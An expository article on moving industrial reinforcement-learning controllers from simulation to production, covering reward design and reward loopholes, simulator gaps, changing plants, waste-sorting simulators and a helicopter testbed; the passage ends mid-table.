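# From simulator to production in industrial reinforcement learning: reward design, changing plants and measuring a policy's effect

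## How a learned controller gets from a simulator to a plant

In reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. Engineers have tried it on many industrial control problems, such as deciding how cold to make the water in a cooling plant, when to start a gas engine, or when to empty a container of sorted waste. These plants already have controllers, usually rules that their engineers wrote by hand. A learned controller is worth installing only if it does better than those rules without damaging equipment or interrupting production. Few learned controllers have met this standard. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, note that most studies in their field never go beyond simulation. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy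 Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a similar lag in data-centre cooling, where algorithms have become more sophisticated but evidence from deployments has not kept pace.

### One temperature every five minutes

In a large building with a chilled-water system, a chiller (a big refrigeration machine) cools the water. Pumps send the water round the building, where it absorbs heat from the air and comes back warm. The chiller uses more electricity to make the water colder, but if the water is too warm on a hot afternoon, the rooms may get hotter than the occupants will accept. Suppose a controller chooses the water temperature every five minutes. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar controller at two real sites. It chose chiller temperatures between 40 and 52 °F (about 4 to 11 °C), along with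 several other settings at each step. The example here uses only the water temperature, which is enough to explain the vocabulary.

The *state* is what the controller observes at a given step: water temperatures, flow rates, outdoor weather and which machines are running. The *action* is the water temperature it picks. The *reward* is the score for that step, and the *reward function* is the formula that produces it. Here the reward is the negative of the energy the plant used in those five minutes, so using less energy gives a higher score. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps states to actions, and in most current work it is a neural network. The *baseline controller* is the existing controller that engineers compare the policy with.

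Textbook theory assumes a Markov decision process, in which the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Real sensors don't capture all of this. A thermometer, for example, doesn't measure how much scale has built up inside a pipe. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they use "state" loosely to mean whatever their sensors recorded.

A good action now can be a bad one over an afternoon, so training aims at the *return*, the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. The quantity to maximise is the expected return of the policy π:

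$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, T is the last step, and the expectation averages over all the ways weather, demand and chance could unfold while π chooses the actions. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later rewards lose weight.

The choice of γ can change which behaviour scores better. Suppose that letting the water warm up uses 30 kilowatt-hours in the first step and 60 in each of the next two, because the chiller then has to cool it back down, while holding a steady temperature uses 45 in all three. With γ at 0.5, the discounted totals are 75 and 78.75, so letting the water warm up looks better. With γ at 0.99, they are about 148 and 134, so the steady temperature looks better. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) interprets γ as the probability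 that the process continues after each step, which makes the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) steps. At five minutes a step, γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of a little over eight hours. A policy meant to exploit cheap electricity at night needs a γ nearer 0.997.

Training raises J(π) through repeated updates to the policy, which algorithms make in different ways. Some learn an action-value function, Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the current policy afterwards. The next policy picks the action with the highest estimate, and the cycle repeats. Others adjust the policy network directly. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common choice in industrial studies, raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and limits how much one update can change the policy. With either approach, the controller has to explore by sometimes taking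 an action other than the one that currently looks best. Exploring in a simulator uses only computing time, but in a building it wastes electricity or makes occupants less comfortable.

### Above the local controllers

The policy in this example sends a *setpoint*, a target value, to a local controller inside the chiller, which runs the machinery until the water reaches that value. Engineers call choosing setpoints supervisory control. In the factory heating network that Lademann and colleagues studied, the learned policy replaces only the supervisory rules on the programmable logic controller, the industrial computer that runs the equipment. The local programs still switch pumps and valves in the right order and hold temperatures steady. In the buildings that Luo and colleagues studied, the management system also checks each action for safety and can change it before the equipment receives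 it.

This arrangement keeps a bad policy away from the most delicate machinery. It also means that the policy learns the physical effects its requests have after passing through other people's software. If an engineer rewrites that software, the same request has a different effect.

### From simulator to limited control

The usual route starts with a simulator, because training on a plant would take too long. Schäfer, Krau and colleagues (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Problem Formulation in Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, trained each policy for a small helicopter testbed over a million steps. On a plant where the controller acts every five minutes, that many steps would take about nine and a half years.

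Engineers build the simulator by modeling the physics of the chillers, pumps and towers together with the logic of their local controllers. They then calibrate it by adjusting the uncertain numbers until simulated temperatures and energy use match recorded ones. Lademann and colleagues describe the effort as substantial, partly because manufacturers often do not disclose how their local controllers work. After training the policy, engineers test it offline. They compare it with the baseline controller on simulated weather and demand that training did not include, and check its choices against operating records. These records only cover settings the old rules used. If those rules always set 44 °F, there is no data on what 48 °F would have done.

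Next the policy receives live data but does not control the plant. In advisory mode it makes suggestions and people decide whether to follow them. Google's data centres worked this way from 2016. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned some new practices from the recommendations but found that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision, and the company moved to direct control. In shadow mode the policy computes actions that nobody carries out, and engineers compare them with the baseline controller's. *Stepping Out of the Shadows* (2024) uses the term differently, for a training method in which both controllers propose an action and the system executes one of the two. Running the policy without executing its actions exposes missing sensor readings, software faults and absurd setpoints,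 but it cannot show how the plant would have responded to those actions.

The last stage is limited control with a *fallback controller*, which takes over when the policy breaks a limit or fails. In Luo and colleagues' deployments, an operator had to flip a switch before the policy could control the building. Control returned to the old rules if the policy broke a constraint by more than the tolerated amount or produced no action, or if either company became uneasy. Google confined its system to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, and Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this gave up some savings.

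Some projects don't use a simulator. Luo and colleagues had no accurate one, so they first trained their controller on records of the plant's operation. Learning from such records without trying actions during training is called *offline reinforcement learning*. They then retrained the controller every day on new data, including data from its own operation.

### The list of nine challenges

The standard account of why this route is hard dates from 2019, when Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, set out nine obstacles:

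1. The policy has to learn from fixed logs of some other controller.
2. The real system yields few samples, and exploring on it has consequences.
3. States and actions have many dimensions, often continuous ones.
4. Safety limits must hold always or nearly always, during learning as well as afterwards.
5. Sensors show only part of the state, so that hidden changes look like randomness or drift.
6. Nobody has fully specified the reward, or it mixes several objectives.
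7. Operators want to understand what the policy is doing.
8. Each action has to arrive in time for the next control step.
9. Sensors, actuators and rewards come with delays, sometimes of unknown length.

On safety they add a warning about the fallback controller: it may exist, but the policy should not count on it.

A longer version, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020; journal publication 2021), reordered the list and turned all nine items except explainability into adjustable handicaps for simulated tasks such as balancing a pole or making a figure walk. Two leading algorithms of the time failed quickly when several handicaps applied at once, even in mild form. This is good evidence that the difficulties compound, but weak evidence about how a current algorithm would do in a chiller plant, which responds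 more slowly than a walking figure and already has a working baseline controller.

Later authors have changed the emphasis more than the contents. Schäfer and colleagues argue that practitioners spend too much effort tuning algorithm settings and too little specifying states, actions and rewards. Lademann and colleagues group the difficulties by states, actions and rewards, which ties each difficulty to a design decision. For instance, limiting the policy to a few fixed setpoints makes operation steadier but may exclude the best solution. Gazi and colleagues treat deployment as a cycle in which the environment changes enough that people must redesign the system and deploy it again. They write about systems that interact with people, such as health apps, but a plant that gains a new boiler poses much the same problem.

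None of the nine headings covers whether a measured improvement came from the policy. That question matters as much as the others to an operator deciding whether to keep paying for a policy. Four problems therefore need separate treatment: the reward differs from the goal, the simulator differs from the plant, the plant changes, and factors other than the policy affect the outcome.

### When the reward is not the goal

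A policy that earns reward only for saving energy can score well by letting the rooms get hot. This is a *reward loophole*, a way to score well on the reward function without doing what its designers wanted. The designers can add a penalty for hot rooms, but they have to think of it first. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observed in 2019 that system owners often don't have a clear idea of what they want to optimise, and discover other quantities they care about once a policy starts optimising the ones they chose.

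Researchers call the exploitation of loopholes reward hacking, and Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave it a formal definition. Take two reward functions, one for the true goal and one for training, and a set of possible policies. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies, π and π′, that the reward functions rank in opposite orders:

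$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In other words, a policy change can improve the training score while making the real result worse. The paper's example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, all equally worth cleaning. If the training reward counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no change can raise the training score while lowering the true one. If it counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone gets a higher training score than cleaning the other two rooms, but a lower true score.

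They also proved that, if policies may choose randomly among actions in any way, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank all policies in the same order or one gives all policies the same expected return. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. Random policies can shift those frequencies slightly in many directions, and for any other pair of functions, some shift raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other.

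Almost every practical reward function is hackable by this standard, so the label is of limited use to an engineer. It means that some change of policy would raise the training reward but worsen performance on the true goal, not that training will necessarily find that change. In experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), which Skalse and colleagues cite, training on deliberately imperfect rewards led to hacking in five settings out of nine. A less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates, is closer to an operator's concern. It applies only to training rewards that correlate with the true goal under some reference policy. Such a reward is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true goal than the reference policy does. In a plant, the natural reference is the baseline controller.

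### When the simulator is not the plant

The *simulation-to-production gap* is the difference between a policy's performance in the simulator and in the working plant. For example, if a simulated valve opens at once and the real one sticks for two minutes, a policy that relies on quick corrections will overshoot in the plant. The gap can reverse which controller performs better. In the heating network that Lademann and colleagues studied, the policy had lower operating costs than the baseline controller in simulation but higher ones in operation.

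Training optimises a policy for the simulator's physics, including its errors, so even a perfect reward function would not close the gap between simulator and plant. One common defence is domain randomization, which varies the simulator's parameters during training so that the policy cannot depend on any single set of values. Another is to train for the worst case within a range of plausible plants. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warn that worst-case training tends to produce overly conservative policies, which is a drawback when the baseline controller is already cautious.

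### When the plant changes

A policy trained on a chiller with a dirty heat exchanger no longer fits the chiller once someone cleans the exchanger. *Non-stationarity* is change over time in the plant, its sensors or its surroundings that makes past data a poor guide to present behaviour. Its three sources call for different remedies.

The controller cannot change *external conditions* such as weather, demand and energy prices. Sensors or data feeds usually report them, and many follow daily or seasonal patterns, so a policy can take them as inputs. The policy may perform poorly in conditions that its training did not cover, such as August weather if it was trained only on spring data.

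Wear and recalibration are harder to detect. Luo and colleagues describe chillers that lose capacity over months to years as scale, dirt and corrosion build up, then recover at once after cleaning. They also describe temperature sensors that drift until a technician resets them. The same action under the same readings then leads to a different result, and the state doesn't include the cause. Adding more history to the input may help with slow drift. After a sudden reset, the controller needs fresh data or a note from the maintenance crew.

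Maus, Atamna and Glasmachers (2025) point out in *Balancing Specialization and Centralization* that when two learning controllers share a plant, each faces a non-stationary environment because the other keeps changing its strategy. These changes can be a response to the policy itself, which makes old records misleading even if the condition of every machine is unchanged.

### When the outcome is not only the policy's doing

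A cooling plant uses less electricity in a mild week whichever controller is running it. Safety checks that alter the policy's actions, hours under the fallback controller, and physical limits also make the policy's effect harder to measure. Maus and colleagues note that in many simulated environments the constraints and dynamics already determine most of what can happen, which makes a policy's contribution difficult to isolate. On a very hot day, with every chiller near full capacity, two quite different policies may have to do almost the same thing. The *headroom*, meaning the largest improvement over the baseline controller that physical and safety limits allow in a given state, is then close to zero, and a poor result is weak evidence about the policy's quality. Engineers can't measure how much energy the baseline controller would have used in the same hours, so they have to estimate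 it to credit a saving to the policy.

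## A simulated waste-sorting plant: reward design and a simple rule that wins

Waste-sorting plants end in a row of large containers, each collecting one type of sorted material. When the controller empties one, a conveyor belt carries all its contents to a press, which compacts them into bales. Presses are expensive and the belt layout leaves room for only a few, so a plant has many more containers than presses. Emptying a container too early wastes press time and energy on a small batch, while emptying it too late risks an overflow, which forces people to stop and restart the plant.

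Since 2023, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum have published a series of simulators of this stage and of the sorting before it. All their tests ran in simulation, so the results are weak evidence about production. The simulators are still useful for studying rewards, because the formulas are public and it is easy to compare a learned policy with a rule of a few lines.

### Filling, pressing and scoring

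Pendyala, Dettmer and colleagues (2023), in *ContainerGym*, estimated their simulator's parameters from a real plant's data. The volume v in container i grows at each step by an average amount α_i plus random noise ε:

$$v_{i,t+1} = \max(0,\; v_{i,t} + \alpha_i + \varepsilon_{i,t}), \qquad \varepsilon_{i,t} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_i^2)$$

The noise covers uneven inflow and imprecise sensors. A step lasts 60 or 120 seconds, and a container holds 40 units. The press takes a fixed time to start, plus a fixed time per bale, so pressing two bales in one run avoids a second start-up. At every step, the policy either empties one container or does nothing.

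The best volumes for emptying are whole multiples of the bale size, because the plant has to send leftover material back to the container. If a press is free, emptying a container at volume v earns

$$r = r_{\text{pen}} + \sum_{j} (h_j - r_{\text{pen}})\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{(v - v_j^*)^2}{2 w_j^2}\right)$$

Here v*_j is an ideal volume, h_j is the reward at that volume (1 for the best, less for the others), and w_j sets how quickly the reward falls on either side. The reward has a bell-shaped (Gaussian) peak at each ideal volume. Far from every peak, it is close to r_pen (−0.1). Trying to empty a container that has nothing in it, or any container while all the presses are busy, also gives −0.1. Doing nothing gives 0. An overflow gives −1 and ends the episode, which is one simulated run.

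That last penalty looks small for an event that halts a plant, since one perfect emptying cancels it. The main deterrent is losing all the reward the policy could have collected in the rest of the episode, a loss that shrinks as the episode nears its end.

The difficulty comes from the shared presses. In an example with invented numbers and no noise, two containers, A and B, share one press. Each container gains one unit a minute. Emptying at 30 units (two bales) gives a reward of 1, emptying at 15 units (one bale) gives 0.6, and both reward peaks have a width of 2. The press takes two minutes to start and three minutes per bale.

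Suppose both containers reach 30 units in the same minute. The policy empties A and earns 1. Emptying takes one minute and pressing takes eight more, so the press is free again after nine minutes. By then B holds 39 units, one short of overflowing, and emptying it earns almost exactly −0.1. The two emptyings earn 0.9 together.

A better policy acts 15 minutes earlier. It empties A when both containers hold 15 units, for a reward of 0.6. The press finishes well before B reaches 30 units, and emptying B then earns 1, for a total of 1.6. The containers now peak about 15 minutes apart. Acting only six minutes early gains almost nothing. Emptying A at 24 units earns about −0.09, and the press is free again just as B reaches 30, so the total is about 0.91. The agent therefore has to learn that taking 0.6 now is better than waiting for 1, because of a clash 15 steps ahead.

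### Learning to do nothing

In 2023, Pendyala and colleagues tried three standard algorithms with mostly default settings: PPO, trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and the deep Q-network (DQN). TRPO is an older method that, like PPO, limits how far one update can move the policy, while DQN learns action values. For each version of the plant, they trained 15 policies per algorithm, which differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance events of a training run. Training lasted 2 million steps with five containers and 5 million with eleven. The scores below are average total rewards over 15 test episodes, for policies trained with two-minute steps.

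| Containers / presses | PPO best | PPO median | TRPO best | TRPO median | DQN best | DQN median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 2 | 51.4 | 49.8 | 38.3 | 16.9 | 43.0 | 7.9 |
| 5 / 5 | 50.4 | 47.2 | 47.4 | 5.4 | 43.3 | 8.6 |
| 11 / 2 | 54.3 | 49.6 | 45.8 | 32.1 | 72.2 | 24.1 |
| 11 / 11 | 47.8 | 42.4 | 50.6 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 13.2 |

With five containers and five presses, TRPO's best run scored 47 and its median run scored 5, so an engineer who trained it only once could have seen a score far above the typical one. PPO's scores varied much less between runs.

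The versions with as many presses as containers served as a control, because a press is always free and the best policy is known to be emptying each container when it reaches its best volume. None of the algorithms found this policy. Another sign that training failed is that the highest score in the table was 50.6 with eleven presses and 72.2 with two. A plant with eleven presses can do anything that a plant with two can, so its best possible score cannot be lower.

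Pendyala and colleagues also wrote a naive rule that empties the first container within one unit of its ideal volume. With eleven containers and eleven presses, the rule emptied a container in 17.4% of steps and PPO in more than 30%. About 90% of the rule's positive rewards were above 0.75. PPO kept emptying too soon, especially the containers that filled slowly. Longer steps helped. With five containers and two presses, the best PPO policy scored 38.6 with one-minute training steps and 51.4 with two-minute steps, probably because the same wait then takes half as many decisions. A policy that explores at random has to choose "do nothing" many times in a row before it receives the reward for a full container.

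In the example above, the better policy empties a container early to avoid a clash. Where presses were scarce, no policy learned to do this, and the naive rule doesn't do it either.

### Easier tasks first

A common remedy for rare rewards is *reward shaping*, which adds small intermediate rewards to guide learning. Another is a *curriculum*, a sequence of training tasks of increasing difficulty. Pendyala, Atamna and Glasmachers (2024), in *Solving a Real-World Optimization Problem Using Proximal Policy Optimization with Curriculum Learning*, used both on a plant with eleven containers and two presses. Some containers took up to five hours, or 300 one-minute steps, to reach their ideal volume.

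The curriculum had five phases. In the first, containers filled at constant rates, there was a press for each container, and an episode lasted only 25 steps. At every step, the reward included a positive term for each container that grew as the container approached its ideal volume. An overflow brought a penalty of −30. The second phase used a stricter reward of 1 for emptying a container within half a unit of its ideal volume and −0.1 otherwise. The third added a small penalty for every emptying, to discourage using the presses too often. The fourth phase introduced the random filling and the shortage of presses. In this phase, the researchers froze the policy and retrained only its value network, the part that predicts future reward, so that bad predictions about the new conditions would not spoil behaviour the policy had already learned. In the fifth phase, they resumed training the policy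 but allowed it to change only slowly.

The baseline was a hand-written controller close to the semi-automated one at the real plant. It empties containers at their target volumes when it can, and at 37 units in an emergency. The learned policy needed 56 emptyings per episode, compared with the baseline's 62, used the presses 12% less, and on average came closer to the ideal volumes. But 1.7% of its emptyings violated the 40-unit safety limit, while the baseline had no violations. With PPO trained without the curriculum, 27% of emptyings were violations.

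Whether the learned policy is better therefore depends on how much harm an overflow does. In a plant where each one stops production, 1.7% could easily outweigh a 12% saving in press time. The figures also come from the best of 15 training runs, so an operator who trains only once should expect worse results.

The baseline could also be improved without learning. *Model predictive control* uses a model of the plant to calculate the best sequence of actions for a short period ahead, carries out the first action, and then calculates again. *A Simplified Optimization for Model Predictive Control of Waste Sorting Press Operations* (2025) describes a version that chooses only how long the press should wait. It improved efficiency by 13.2% over a standard analytic procedure and prevented all overflows in ten test scenarios. Without a trial on the same simulated plant, we can't tell which approach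 is better. But model predictive control is a serious alternative for an operator with a usable model of the plant, because it needs no training runs and so avoids the risk that training will exploit a loophole in the reward.

### Sorting and pressing together

The material in the containers depends on the sorting machine upstream. *SortingEnv* (Maus, Zengeler and Glasmachers, 2025) simulates that machine in two versions. The controller changes the belt speed in the first version, while in the second it chooses among sorting modes and gets more information about the material. In October 2025, Maus and colleagues connected the sorting simulator to ContainerGym, with five containers and two presses. A learned policy could now also control the pressing, which earlier versions had left to a fixed rule.

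The sorting policy chooses between two modes, each of which improves accuracy for certain materials. Its reward depends on purity, the share of a container's contents that belongs there. The simulator averages the differences between each container's purity and its required threshold, scales the average and applies the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that keeps the result between −1 and 1. A small change in purity clearly changes the reward near the threshold, but the curve flattens farther away, which keeps training stable. Because the differences are averaged, a very pure container can make up for an impure one, although a buyer might still reject the impure bales.

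The pressing reward has two parts. At every step, the policy receives a reward that rises with the overall fill level of the containers, to encourage throughput. When it starts a press, it receives a second reward that follows a zigzag, highest at whole numbers of bales and lowest halfway between them, with a bonus for pressing several full bales at once.

The researchers compared a modular arrangement, in which one policy sorts and another presses, with a monolithic one, in which a single policy does both and maximises the plain sum of the two rewards. The pressing policy has eleven possible actions: five containers times two presses, plus doing nothing. The monolithic policy has twenty-two, because it combines each of these with one of two sorting modes.

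Training both policies at once would create the moving target described in the previous section, because the sorting policy affects what reaches each container. Maus and colleagues avoided this by training the sorting policy first and keeping it fixed while the pressing policy learned. The pressing policy therefore fits one particular sorting policy, so anyone who later retrains the sorter may have to retrain the presser as well.

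They also trained each arrangement with and without *action masking*, which removes invalid or forbidden actions before the policy chooses. If m(a, s) is 1 for a valid action and 0 for an invalid one, the policy picks from

$$\pi_{\text{mask}}(a \mid s) = \frac{m(a,s)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} m(a',s)\,\pi(a' \mid s)}$$

Without the mask, the simulator ignored invalid requests and the step passed. If one press is busy, five of the pressing policy's eleven actions are requests to use it, and choosing any of them wastes a step in which the other press could have started. If both are busy, ten actions have the same effect as doing nothing, so the rewards that follow carry no information about which of them was best.

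All the policies trained without masking had clearly negative total rewards, better than random choices but far worse than the rule-based controller, whose total was well above zero. Among these policies, the modular arrangement did better than the monolithic one. With masking, both arrangements reached positive totals and the monolithic policy was slightly ahead, but the rule-based controller still beat every learned policy.

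That controller sets the sorting mode to favour the most abundant material group on the belt and empties the fullest container as soon as a press is free. It is not designed to produce a whole number of bales.

Maus and colleagues tested each policy on ten simulated runs with new random material, but trained each with a single random seed. The ten runs show how a given policy copes with different material, but not how much results vary between training runs. PPO, the algorithm they used, was the steadiest of the three in the 2023 tests, yet in one version of the plant its best run scored 27.9 and its median run 17.6. The small differences between the modular and monolithic arrangements could easily come from such variation. Training also lasted only 100,000 steps, a twentieth of the smallest number used in 2023. The researchers add that their simulator leaves out sensor noise and that the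 rule may suit this environment unusually well.

The effect of masking is harder to interpret because the sorting policy, tested together with the rule-based presser, also improved. The paper's example of an invalid action is a request for a busy press, and a policy that only switches between two sorting modes never makes such a request. Part of the improvement may therefore come from differences between single training runs. Masking could still plausibly help a lot with pressing, where it removes many useless actions.

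A masked policy's score combines what the policy learned with the knowledge of the engineers who wrote the mask, so a fair comparison would include a policy that chooses at random from the valid actions. In real plants, a mask can rule out much more than physically impossible actions, for example by requiring a machine to run for a minimum time once it has started. Pendyala and colleagues (2024) applied their mask only after training, to keep the policy within the plant's layout. This prevents invalid requests, but the policy did not benefit from learning with fewer options.

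### Does paying for full containers reward waiting?

The reward for fill level in the October 2025 benchmark could in principle be a loophole. The reasoning below is based on the published description, not on observed results.

Consider one container that gains α units per step, has capacity K, and always goes to the press at volume V. Let c be the payment per step when the container is completely full, and B(V) the reward for pressing. Over a cycle the container is on average half as full as it is at the end, and a cycle takes V/α steps. Its average reward per step is then

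$$R(V) = \frac{cV}{2K} + \frac{\alpha B(V)}{V}$$

The first term grows with V, so the reward for fill level encourages waiting. The second term usually favours pressing sooner, because waiting longer means fewer pressing rewards. If pressing two bales together brings at least twice the reward of pressing one, waiting for the second bale is always better. If the reward is the same for two bales as for one, say 1, waiting is better when α is less than cb²/K, where b is the bale size. With c = 0.1, b = 10 and K = 40, waiting is better for containers that gain less than a quarter of a unit per step.

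This may be what the plant needs up to a point, since larger batches save press time, but the reward term continues past the last whole bale. With the same numbers and α = 0.2, a container pressed at 20 units yields about 0.035 per step, while one that stays full and is never pressed yields 0.1. A policy could then score well by filling the containers and never emptying them. Maus and colleagues don't give the size of the reward term and describe no penalty for overflow, so these numbers show only that the loophole is possible. Someone with the code could check by retraining with c set to zero and comparing the number of good bales.

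The rule never selects waiting as an action, but if both presses are busy most of the time, the containers fill up while they queue, and the rule still earns the payment for full containers. Its success therefore doesn't show that waiting earns little.

The 2024 curriculum rewarded fill level more safely. A container at a fraction x of its ideal volume earned 1 − √(1 − x) per step, and −0.1 per step once it went past the ideal. A controller that empties the container at the ideal volume averages one third per step over a cycle, while one that empties it at half that volume averages about 0.14. Emptying too early or too late therefore reduces the reward. The curriculum also used this fill-level reward only in the first phase and trained the final policy on the stricter reward.

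A more general solution is to pay for changes in the fill level. Let Φ(s) be any measure of how full the containers are, and at each step add γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) to the reward. When these payments are summed over an episode with the usual discounting, all the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The policy receives extra reward for each unit that enters a container and loses that reward when the container empties. If the potential Φ counts as zero at the end of the episode, the total extra reward depends only on the starting state, so it can speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

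Small choices in a reward function can matter in other kinds of production too. Wegmann, Gruenhag and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Production Planning and Control*, tried 117 reward functions on one scheduling problem, in which a machinery maker assigns floor space to machines for final installation. Among the examples they report, the average wait ranged from 42.3 days with the worst reward to 12.8 with the best, and on-time delivery from 13.5% to 49.5%. Very bad rewards account for most of that range, since their simple first attempt already achieved 16.3 days and 42.7%. Whether the reward was linear, squared or exponential made little difference, while strong penalties for forbidden actions and rewards given only at the end of an episode made the schedules worse. The study covers a single company, and because it changes one feature at a time, it can miss combinations that work well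 together. Choosing the best of so many candidates on the same five test sets also probably overstates how well that candidate performs.

### Starting from good examples

If random exploration rarely finds a good sequence of actions, a policy can also learn from examples. *Leveraging Genetic Algorithms for Efficient Demonstration Generation in Real-World Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Maus, Atamna and Glasmachers, 2025) used a genetic algorithm to produce examples for the sorting task. The algorithm repeatedly recombines and alters the best action sequences found so far. Policies that learned from these examples did better than policies trained in the normal way.

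*Evolutionary Warm-Starts for Reinforcement Learning in Industrial Continuous Control* (Maus, Frank and Glasmachers, 2026) extended the idea to a version of the sorting machine with a continuous control, in which the policy decides how much material to feed in at each step. Feeding more raises throughput but makes the sorting less accurate. For each of 100 simulated runs, an optimisation method called CMA-ES searched for the best complete sequence of feed rates. The random events were fixed in advance, so the search could in effect plan for material that had not yet arrived. No real controller could do that, but the sequences are useful as examples. A policy first learned to imitate them and then continued with ordinary PPO training.

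The average scores on 20 new runs, where closer to zero is better, were:

| Controller | Score |
|---|---|
| CMA-ES with full foresight | −8.8 |
| PPO after imitation, end of training | −14.9 |
| Constant feed at the low setting (0.1) | −30.0 |
| PPO from scratch, best point in training | −42.5 |
| Rule-based controller | −46.2 |
| Random feed | −92.5 |
| PPO from scratch, end of training | −142.0 |

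Starting from examples made a large difference. PPO trained from scratch beat the rule at one point in training, but then deteriorated until it was worse than random. The final version would have been a bad controller to install, so an engineer would have needed a reliable way to identify the best one.

The table also shows that the rule used as a baseline in this study was weak, since keeping the feed constant at a low setting scored considerably better. This is because going from no throughput to full throughput adds only 0.5 to the reward per step, while letting the purity of one of the two materials fall a tenth below its threshold subtracts about 1. A cautious plant that processes little material therefore scores quite well, although an operator with lorries waiting to unload would probably rate it lower. The policy that learned from examples also beat the constant setting, which is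 much better evidence of its quality than beating the rule. The foresight score gives a rough upper limit for further improvement, though part of the remaining difference comes from knowledge of the future that no policy could have.

### When there are too few presses

Better training cannot create press time. The filling and pressing equations imply a simple limit. If container i always goes to the press at volume V_i and keeps it busy for g_i(V_i) steps, a single press can keep up only if

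$$\sum_i \frac{\alpha_i\, g_i(V_i)}{V_i} \le 1$$

In the two-container example, a container that empties at 30 units needs about eight minutes of pressing every half hour, or 27% of the press's time. One press can serve three such containers. Four would need 107% of the press's time, so material accumulates whatever the controller does. Emptying at 15 units instead increases each container's share to a third of the press's time.

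*Curriculum RL meets Monte Carlo Planning* (Pendyala and Glasmachers, 2025) studied how close a policy can get to such a limit. The researchers simulated plants with 7 to 12 containers and one press. Each container had two ideal volumes, a high one at roughly 60 to 75% of capacity and a low one at 30 to 40%. PPO trained directly on this task never learned to use the high one. With 7 to 11 containers, it emptied each container about 30 to 35 times per run, while a policy trained with a curriculum needed about 20. The results give no figure for directly trained PPO with 12 containers, but the researchers report that its runs more often ended early because of an overflow.

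Their curriculum changed the reward in three phases. At first, the policy earned a reward only for emptying a container at the higher of two target volumes. Then either target earned a reward, and finally the policy had to come within one unit of one of them. The resulting policy timed individual containers well but still didn't account for upcoming clashes, when two containers would need the press at once. So the researchers simulated two million cases of two containers filling side by side and trained a separate classifier to predict these clashes. During operation, if the policy chose to do nothing and the classifier predicted a high risk of a clash, the system emptied the container most at risk.

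With seven containers, this reduced the time that containers near their high volume had to wait for the press from 82 to 34 of 600 steps in the median training run. As in the two-container example, the system did this by using the low volume far more often. The improvement came from combining the policy with the classifier, because the policy alone had not learned to make that trade-off.

With twelve containers, the same measure fell only from 196 to 176 steps. The press was hardly ever idle, so a better schedule had almost no spare time to use. Pendyala and Glasmachers conclude that such a plant may need a second press.

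## A helicopter testbed and robotic assembly: rewards and simulators tested on laboratory hardware

None of the waste-sorting policies ran on real equipment. Testing a policy on a laboratory machine is much easier than testing it in a plant, because a robot arm or a small test rig resets in seconds and a failed attempt rarely breaks anything expensive. Researchers can therefore run a trial twenty times, change one thing and run it another twenty.

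### A helicopter that learned to use its motors

Schäfer and colleagues used the Quanser Aero 2, a beam with a rotor at each end, set up to tilt only up and down. Ten times a second, the policy sets a motor voltage between −24 and 24 V to bring the beam to a target angle. Its inputs are the current angle, the change since the last step, and the target. The reward is the negative of the angle error.

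The test lasts 80 seconds and sets a new target angle every ten seconds, up to 40° in either direction. A beam that stayed level throughout would have an average error of 16.25°. No controller can achieve zero error, because the beam needs time to move. Even if the beam moved at a steady speed and reached each new target in just under two seconds, the average error would be about 3°.

In the original version, every training episode repeated this test from a level start. The researchers then tested four changes: rescaling the observations and the voltage to run from −1 to 1 (normalisation), drawing random targets, lengthening episodes from 80 to 100,000 seconds, and starting each episode at a random angle. They tried each change alone, then combined all four and removed one at a time. They trained each version ten times in simulation, for a million steps per run, using PPO with default settings.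 The step counts in the table are averages over the runs that reached an error of 4°.

| Version | Runs reaching 4° | Steps to reach it | Final error | Average voltage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 of 10 | – | 6.9° | 2.8 V |
| Normalisation only | 10 of 10 | 63,000 | 2.9° | 8.8 V |
| Random targets only | 1 of 10 | 940,000 | 6.4° | 2.8 V |
| Long episodes only | 3 of 10 | 887,000 | 5.5° | 3.2 V |
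| Random start only | 4 of 10 | 873,000 | 4.8° | 3.4 V |
| All four | 10 of 10 | 40,000 | 3.1° | 21.5 V |
| All but normalisation | 6 of 10 | 595,000 | 3.7° | 3.8 V |
| All but random targets | 10 of 10 | 42,000 | 2.9° | 10.3 V |
| All but long episodes | 10 of 10 | 35,000 | 3.0° | 13.0 V |
| All but random start | 10 of 10 | 34,000 | 3.1° | 21.3 V |
| All four, plus voltage penalty | 10 of 10 | 26,000 | 3.1° | 4.3 V |
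| Same, trained on the hardware | 1 of 1 | 200,000 | 3.6° | 3.9 V |

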